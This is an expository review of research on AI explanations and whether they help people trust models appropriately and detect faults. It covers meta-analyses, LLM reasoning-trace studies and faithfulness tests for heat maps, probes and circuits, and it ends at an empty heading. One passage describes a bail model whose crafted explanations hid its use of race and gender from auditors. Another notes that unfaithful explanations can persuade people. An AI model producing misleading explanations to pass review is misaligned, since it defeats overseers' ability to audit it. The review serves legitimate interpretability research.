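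The way the researcher makes the model worse matters. Miller suggests adding random noise, which is easy and gives precise control. But random errors have no cause that an explanation could reveal, whereas the husky classifier's errors had an obvious one. An experiment with noise may therefore understate the value of explanations that expose systematic faults, which are the faults a developer most needs to find. A better test of such explanations would compare a classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow with one trained on varied photographs.

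Miller also requires that participants know they have something to lose, because without risk there is no trust to measure. Researchers usually pay a bonus for correct answers or turn the task into a game with points. In one of his own experiments, participants set up a leaderboard and asked to play again without pay. He admits that losing a bonus is not comparable to undergoing an invasive medical procedure, and that results from low-stakes experiments shouldn't reassure anyone about high-stakes situations.

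A hospital can't deliberately use a damaged model on some patients, and Miller accepts that his designs don't work where researchers can't vary trustworthiness. He concludes that studies in such settings can't measure the effect of explanations on trust. That seems too strict, because models also get better or worse through software updates, new scanners and changes in the patients. A hospital could check whether its doctors rely on the model more when it improves and less when it gets worse. This evidence would be weaker than an experiment's, because other things change at the same time, but it would come from doctors treating real patients. To calculate the two ratios, the hospital would also need a record of what each doctor thought before seeing the model's answer.

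## Do explanations help people trust the right outputs?

If explanations calibrate trust, people who see them should follow a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Several research teams have pooled earlier studies and found that explanations are associated with slightly more trust, and that adding an explanation to a model's output hardly improves people's decisions. Some experiments have found clear benefits, though, and there are plausible reasons why those explanations worked when others didn't.

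### What the combined studies found

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which indicates how precise the estimate is, runs from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4 per cent of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results, and the scale they cite supports "weak".

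Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, so the result is mainly about what people report. It also doesn't establish the cause, because a user who likes a product may rate it as both clear and trustworthy. Atf and Lewis combined trust from "trust enforcement", in which an organisation shows people selected information to win them over, with trust from "trust empowerment", in which it gives them everything relevant and lets them decide. An increase in the first kind of trust could be undesirable.

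They also describe a project in Vienna where local people helped design a digital tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The participants appreciated the detailed account of how the tool worked, but they trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

None of this shows whether people make better decisions. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) combined results from 27 articles whose experiments scored each of a participant's decisions as right or wrong. Of the first 221 articles he assessed in full, he excluded 83 because they didn't measure how well people did the task.

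Haag reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. People who got a model's advice with an explanation did much better than people who got no help, but only slightly better than people who got the advice alone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had found similar results from nine articles, with more uncertainty.

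| | Explained advice compared with no help | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 9 articles | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 27 articles | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 means about five more right answers in every 100, and an effect of 0.09 means about one. Nearly all the benefit comes from the model's output.

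Even the one extra answer is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its methods distorted the result. For example, some researchers hadn't said how they assigned people to groups, and some had dropped participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in the studies at low risk (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk (0.11 to 0.45). When he left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). However, the comparison may understate how useful explanations are, because some of the people who got "advice alone" also saw how confident the model was, which may have helped them.

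The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Haag found effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Although the average effect is small, Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so an explanation might do considerable harm or good depending on where it is used.

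### Worse together than apart

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people and AI working together with each working alone, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Explanations from the AI did not significantly change either result.

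It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, people and AI together beat both people alone and the AI alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks.

| Share of right answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
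|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people scored 69 per cent but would have scored 73 by accepting every answer from the AI, so they must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, a patient with a diagnostic app is worse off than a radiologist with the same model, because the patient needs more help judging the output and has less of the knowledge needed to use an explanation.

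Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations and study how to divide tasks between people and AI. Their evidence for putting less emphasis on explanations is indirect, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without in many other ways. Haag compared groups that did the same task with and without explanations, which is a better test, and also found very little benefit.

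### How trust can rise while decisions barely improve

In the example of the two doctors, explanations led to much more switching but not to better choices about when to switch. The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose a person and a model disagree on $N$ yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in a share $q$ of them. An explanation then makes her more likely to switch to the model's answer, by the same amount $d$ whether the model is right or wrong. The change in her number of right answers is

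$$Ndq-Nd(1-q)=Nd(2q-1)$$

Suppose a user and a model disagree on 100 cases, and the model is right in 55 of them. If an explanation makes the user 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the model's answer, she follows the model in 20 more cases but has a net gain of only two right answers.

If the person and the model are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, so $q$ is 0.5. The gain is then zero, however persuasive the explanation is.

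In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer questions from the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The study predates today's language models, but the same problem applies to any model whose explanations persuade people equally well of right and wrong answers.

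When a model is better than the person using it, an explanation can improve her decisions just by persuading her to follow the model, so the results of some experiments are hard to interpret. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some got no explanation, some got scores for how much each feature of the house mattered, and others got one of two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted a price above €400,000 if the house had had 120 square metres of floor space. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 115 to 130 square metres.

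People who saw interval counterfactuals estimated house prices significantly more accurately than people who saw no explanation. In a later round, when participants could price a house themselves or let the AI do it, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often. Neither result held for the other two kinds of explanation. Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations are superior, although they also report no statistically significant differences between the explanation types. The effect on people's choices disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

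Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, so the explanations could have improved their estimates just by persuading them to follow it. Röber and colleagues also asked participants to predict the AI's prices for new houses, and the interval group did no better than the group without explanations. A stronger test would include houses that the AI badly mispriced and check whether the interval group was quicker to reject those prices.

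### Readable models and misleading explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran that kind of test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in all. People estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple linear model with either two or eight features. Some could see how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Every version gave the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

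Participants who saw the inside of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it any more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, people who could see its workings were less likely to correct it than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think they had too much information to attend to, which made them less likely to notice that the flat was unusual.

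This result counts against the argument that readable models solve the problem. The participants saw the model itself, so they had a faithful account of it, and they understood it well enough to predict it, but they still missed the errors that mattered. However, they had only a few minutes' experience of the task. Caruana's colleagues, who noticed the asthma rule, were researchers looking for faults in a whole model, and they had time to think about each rule. Readable models may therefore still help developers, even if they don't help a person judging one flat.

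Explanations can also mislead developers and auditors. In *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, then explained it with short rules. The misleading explanations left out race and gender and cited acceptable features correlated with them, such as previous time in jail. These explanations closely matched the model's outputs, so checking for that match wouldn't have exposed them. Law students who saw the misleading rules were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw rules citing race and gender.

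The students objected to the model when its explanation revealed the problem, as a good reviewer should. But their judgement depended on an explanation that the model's builder could choose. A lender with the same incentives could take several explanations that fit its model about equally well and pick the one that doesn't mention postcodes.

### Explanations from language models

A chatbot can fluently explain any answer, including a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of written explanation on people who would struggle to check the answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and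 four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

There were 25 people in each of five groups. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it produces before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers. (The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report.)

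| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures don't support this very well. Traces led people to accept more wrong answers, but acceptance of right answers rose even more, so the gap between the two grew. They also state in their introduction that these explanations significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, false trust was highest (47.3 per cent) in the group that saw no explanation and lowest (40.9 per cent) in the group that saw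 both sides.

The share of correct judgements rose from 53.8 per cent with the answer alone to 60.4 per cent with either the trace or both sides. Each group had only about 200 judgements, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

If the pattern is real, the choice between traces and two-sided arguments depends on how often the model is right. They led to the same accuracy here because half the answers were wrong. If people kept the same acceptance rates for right and wrong answers with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, those who read traces would judge about 73 per cent of answers correctly and those who read both sides about 66 per cent. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90 per cent of the time. Arguments against the answer are more useful when accepting a wrong one would do serious harm, as with a drug dose.

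Participants rated traces and summaries as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although these supposedly record its reasoning. Traces and summaries seemed most useful to people who were familiar with a problem, perhaps because they could follow the steps well enough to find a mistake. Arguments for and against worked best for people who weren't confident they could solve the problem.

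Palod and colleagues review other experiments on language models, which had similarly mixed results. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or contained inconsistencies. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw only one explanation trusted an answer just as much when the explanation was unfaithful as when it was faithful. Readers can look up a source or notice a contradiction, but the text of an unfaithful explanation may contain no sign that it is unfaithful.

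### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld proposed a general account of these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the model's answer. In one of their examples, a model claims that a certain exit from a maze is the right one and draws the route. Anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, the claim that 8,633 is not a prime number is hard to assess on its own, but a reader who is told that 8,633 is 89 times 97 can check it by multiplying.

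A feature attribution can rarely show that a model's answer is right. If a doctor sees that a model put most weight on a patient's age and blood pressure, she learns something about the model, but she still can't tell whether the patient is going to have a stroke. She would have to know how age and blood pressure should combine in this case, and if she knew that, she would hardly need the model. An attribution can occasionally give reason to doubt an answer, as when the pixels it marks as important lie far from the lesion.

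On this account, an explanation that lets someone verify an answer doesn't have to be faithful to the model. A route drawn through the maze proves that the exit is correct even if the model found the exit in some other way and added the route afterwards. So evidence about the answer may be more useful than evidence about the model to someone using a single output. But a developer can learn little from one correct route about how the model will handle other mazes. A faithful explanation of how it finds routes might show her that it fails whenever the exit is on the left.

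Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a matter of costs and benefits. If a model is wrong with probability $e$, catching an error is worth $b$, and checking costs $c$, then a check is worth making when

$$e\,b>c$$

Suppose an online worker earns 20 cents for each right answer and the model is wrong one time in ten. A check that always catches the error is worth 2 cents on average. If each check takes a minute, checking earns her $1.20 an hour, and she would do better to accept the model's answer. If a clear explanation cuts the check to five seconds, checking earns her $14.40 an hour and may be worth her time.

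In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 participants solve mazes with an AI's help, and varied the effort of checking its answers and the reward for being right. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard but not when they were easy, because people could check the answer to an easy maze about as easily without an explanation. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was simpler to follow or when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

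Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit because their explanations saved people no effort. That would explain the disappointing averages without implying that explanations can't work. The inequality also implies that people have less reason to check a model as it improves, because $e$ falls and each check brings less benefit. The few errors that remain are then more likely to go unnoticed, unless the stakes rise or checking takes less effort.

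Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses keep doctors from acting on their first impression too quickly. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to swap in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. In some versions, participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it.

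These versions reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. But users rated them worse, and tended to like the most effective designs least. A company that chose designs by user preference would probably pick one that led users to accept more of the AI's errors. The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the method may help least with people who are most inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests.

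Friction can also make people reject good advice. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues of several ways to change how much people rely on advice from language models. The interventions reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. In the equation for persuasion, such an intervention makes $d$ negative, so people accept fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Whether they benefit again depends on how often the model is right when they disagree with it.

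### Learning when to follow the model

Participants in most of these experiments never find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers collected by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included any condition in which participants were told the correct answers.

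Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, they compared people and AI together with the better of the person and the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse by 0.31, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

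People who are repeatedly shown the correct answer after an explanation could learn what explanations look like when the model is wrong. Without that feedback, they can judge an explanation only by how sensible it seems. If explanations therefore help in some conditions and do harm in others, that could also be why they made no difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis.

The evidence for this is still thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without it, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in some other way that mattered. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues reran their analysis with each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, but they can't rule out factors that nobody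 recorded. They call their results "by no means definitive", but their claim that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can learn from feedback is stronger than the data support.

Feedback is also hard to get in many settings where people want explanations. A bank finds out whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Its loan officers could learn to spot some of the model's bad approvals but would learn almost nothing about its bad refusals. Hospitals could give doctors better feedback by training them on old scans with known diagnoses, showing them the model's output and explanation first and the diagnosis afterwards.

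### Does it matter whether the explanation is correct?

Even with feedback, people can learn only from explanations that contain useful information. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how correct an explanation must be to help people predict a model's outputs. They showed 200 people wiggly lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on a peak or valley hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heat map marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly used. Because the researchers had built the lines, they knew the right place to highlight and could shift the heat map by an exact amount.

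Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four levels of correctness, meaning how much of the highlighted region overlapped with the true one. Participants first practised on 20 lines, predicting the AI's classification of each line and then seeing it. They then predicted its classification of 20 more lines without feedback. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent on average.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average share predicted correctly | Could describe the AI's rule |
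|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100, and the results for 85 per cent were inconclusive. Going from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, probably because people were already close to guessing. At those two levels, nobody predicted more than 75 per cent of the lines correctly. An explanation that highlights mostly the right region can therefore be nearly useless, at least when people have no other knowledge to rely on. Baer and colleagues chose an unfamiliar task because someone who knows what a bird looks like can ignore a bad heat map. They didn't include a group without explanations, so it's unclear whether the worst heat maps misled people or just didn't help them.

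Fully correct heat maps weren't enough either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the lines correctly, while many others remained near chance. The heat maps showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Only 12 of the 23 could describe this rule, though the rest may have learned it without being able to put it into words.

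Even with feedback, only the group with fully correct heat maps averaged clearly above chance during practice. Participants were predicting a model, not deciding when to rely on it, so this doesn't contradict Berger and colleagues. But it suggests that feedback may do little good when the explanations point to the wrong place.

People were also poor judges of whether the explanations had helped them. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 per cent correctness 40 per cent agreed, and at 55 per cent correctness 37 per cent did, though hardly anyone in those two groups could describe the rule.

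## Are the explanations themselves reliable?

Baer and colleagues knew how correct their heat maps were because they had built the lines that the AI classified. For an ordinary neural network, nobody has the correct explanation to compare a heat map with, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They change something about the model or the input that should change the explanation, or something that shouldn't, and check whether the explanation changes.

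### Why people's approval isn't evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should test faithfulness separately from plausibility, without asking people to judge the explanation. People who don't know how a model works can only compare its explanation with their own idea of the task. If a model predicts a disease from patients' ID numbers, people judging its explanations will probably prefer an unfaithful one that lists symptoms.

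Explanations that improve people's decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would follow the model more often when it is right. The system would do very well on measures of appropriate reliance, even though its highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

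Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that a model is readable because its designers say so. Many language models have an attention mechanism, which controls how much each word draws on the others. Researchers often treated its weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on this practice. The warning applies less to a short list of rules, because the rules are the whole computation.

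Some tests of faithfulness rely on questionable assumptions. One is that two models reason in the same way if they always give the same answers. Two pupils can both answer 56 to 7 times 8, one from memory and one by adding up sevens, and a faithful explanation should distinguish them. Another assumption, which underlies tests of stability, is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are similar. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) defines stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, unless the difference between the inputs matters a lot for the task. If a bank's explanation for refusing a loan changes completely when the applicant's income rises by one dollar, the applicant has reason to doubt it.

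An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation and the model disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

### Scrambling the model

A network's parameters hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of its outputs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps. They made a heat map for a trained image classifier, randomised the layer nearest the output and made another. They continued layer by layer until every layer was random, and compared each new map with the original.

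They also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network to memorise them. The network matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images but could only guess on new ones. Its heat maps should therefore look different from those of a network trained on the real labels.

The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, and its maps barely changed even when every parameter was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a photograph without using a model. A doctor might find such a map convincing because it traces the organs neatly, even though the method would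 trace them just as neatly for a network that had learned nothing.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the input:

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image, $S$ is the model's score for a class, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. After randomisation these maps still looked similar, although the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, no longer matched the original. A black pixel has the value zero, so the product is zero whatever the model does. A white digit on a black background therefore stays visible in the map even if the network is random.

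Passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the parameters to generate random speckles would also pass, since new parameters would produce new speckles. A failure may be due as much to the images as to the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Researchers still use the original procedure, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It takes little computation and can rule out a method whose explanations don't depend on the model.

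### Deleting what supposedly matters

If a heat map correctly identifies the pixels a model depends on, greying them out should make the model much less accurate. But a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model may fail because the image is unfamiliar, regardless of which pixels are missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because damaged photographs are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so the lost information accounts for only about 13 points of the original 76-point fall. LIME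 also greys out parts of photographs, so it could have the same problem.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a method called "remove and retrain". They delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. In an artificial example with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, they deliberately ranked the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until they had removed all the useless inputs.

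On three large photograph datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients (a refinement that sums gradients over many faded copies of the image) and guided backpropagation did no better than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy heat maps, did much better. The gradient had passed the randomisation tests, so a heat map can depend on the model and still identify the important pixels poorly.

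Retraining can give a faithful heat map a bad score, because the new network isn't the one that the map explained. Suppose signs of a disease appear in both lungs, but the original model uses only the left. A faithful heat map ranks the left lung first. When that lung is deleted from the images, the retrained network learns to use the right lung and remains accurate, so the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide an effect until all of them are deleted, and they delete different amounts to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

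*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a heat map picks out a bird precisely, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the blurriness of the heat maps persistently biases the scores. Remove and retrain is probably better at showing which pixels are informative in a dataset than which ones a particular model used.

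### Planting a defect

Researchers can better test whether explanations are reliable by giving a model a known fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays, from which a model estimates bone age, and added a hospital tag to every image from a child who hadn't reached puberty. They trained one model on the altered set and another on clean images. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background instead.

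They then checked that the fault was real by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these images moved into the linked class, they counted the model as defective. A normal model had to stay below 10 per cent for every signal and class. When a defective model classifies a tagged image, the correct heat map highlights only the tag.

Four heat-map methods found the tag reasonably well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 on the bone-age task, where 1 is a perfect match. But they also highlighted it for normal models that did not use it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A developer seeing such a map could easily reject a sound model. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

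A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps that defective and normal models produced for these images, reasoning that if the maps were alike, nothing in them would alert her. They concluded that the methods couldn't reliably expose an unknown fault. On the bone-age task, however, three of the four methods had similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. That difference would have been little help to a developer without a normal model for comparison, and the maps couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the image.

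The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). It warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
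|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The concept test measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. Only people who had both this test and a warning rejected the defective model. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept tests rated the defective model 3, one point below the normal model. The explanations may therefore have had some value, but a rating of 3 indicates doubt and might not stop a release.

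These results weaken the hope that explanations will reveal problems developers hadn't thought to test for. A heat map can expose the tag only if the developer happens to explain a tagged image. With a readable model like Caruana's, the developer could find it by reading every term. The finding isn't settled, though. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown faults, and argues that some explanations may.

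### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, 10,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 500 spurious findings.

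*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It collects reports of heat maps, sparse autoencoders and circuits that gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. It also presents new experiments with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. For instance, a probe that can tell positive film reviews from negative ones might seem to show that the network represents sentiment.

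In one experiment, probes could identify the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, far better than chance. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters, they found no layer where probes on the trained network did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A word such as "terrible" is already in the input, and traces of it survive even random processing, so a probe can detect it even when the network has done nothing useful with it.

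Other findings held up in this comparison. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names did clearly better with the later layers of Pythia, another small language model, than with versions that had random processing. The comparison separates what training added from what was already in the input. But even when a probe does better on the trained model, that doesn't show that the model uses the information.

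The proposed test runs the same interpretability method on $B$ randomised networks and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

where $k$ is the number of randomised networks whose explanation fits at least as well as the real one's. If none of 100 does, $\hat p$ is about 0.01. Even 20 networks are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the test needn't be expensive. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network, or shuffle the labels, depending on which alternative they want to rule out.

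*The Dead Salmons* calls this "a low bar" and proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation $e$ should predict the answers to questions about the model, such as what it would output if someone switched off a component. Its error is the average

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ for the model on the chosen inputs, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the gap between them. The distribution $\mu$ sets the weight of each question. LIME fits this scheme because its small linear model predicts the output when pieces of the input are missing.

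Under this proposal, researchers would state which questions they asked, what kinds of explanation they allowed and how uncertain the result is. They could still choose questions that suit their favourite explanation, but readers could see that they had. *The Dead Salmons* exempts research on what people understand from an explanation, as well as exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them.

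### One behaviour, many circuits

Sometimes several explanations fit the evidence equally well. An explanation is identifiable if no other fits as well, apart from trivial variants of it. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example where identifiability fails, adapted here to a lending model. Suppose a network records whether an applicant lives in a certain postcode in two internal units, A and B, and refuses the loan if either is active. A circuit with only A reproduces every decision, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

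The researcher can settle this by switching on A and B separately for an applicant from a different postcode. The model refuses her when A is on, which rules out the circuit with only B, and also when B is on, which rules out the circuit with only A. That leaves the circuit with both. If a developer tries to remove the postcode rule by deleting only A, B will still make the model refuse the same people. Researchers have seen a similar effect in language models, called the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for a deleted one.

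Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, meaning ways to read their units as logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

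They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could be carrying it out. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In these matches, changing the network's internal state always had the effect the algorithm predicted, so even experiments on the internals did not single out one explanation.

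The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

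The totals may exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but the circuits for A and B each accurately describe part of a redundant mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also studied only tiny networks. They accept that large language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

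Having several explanations is a problem for some uses but not others. A developer who only wants to predict the model's outputs on familiar inputs can use any circuit that does so. If she wants to predict its behavior on new inputs, it matters which circuit she picks, because circuits that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on new ones.

### Do two runs find the same features?

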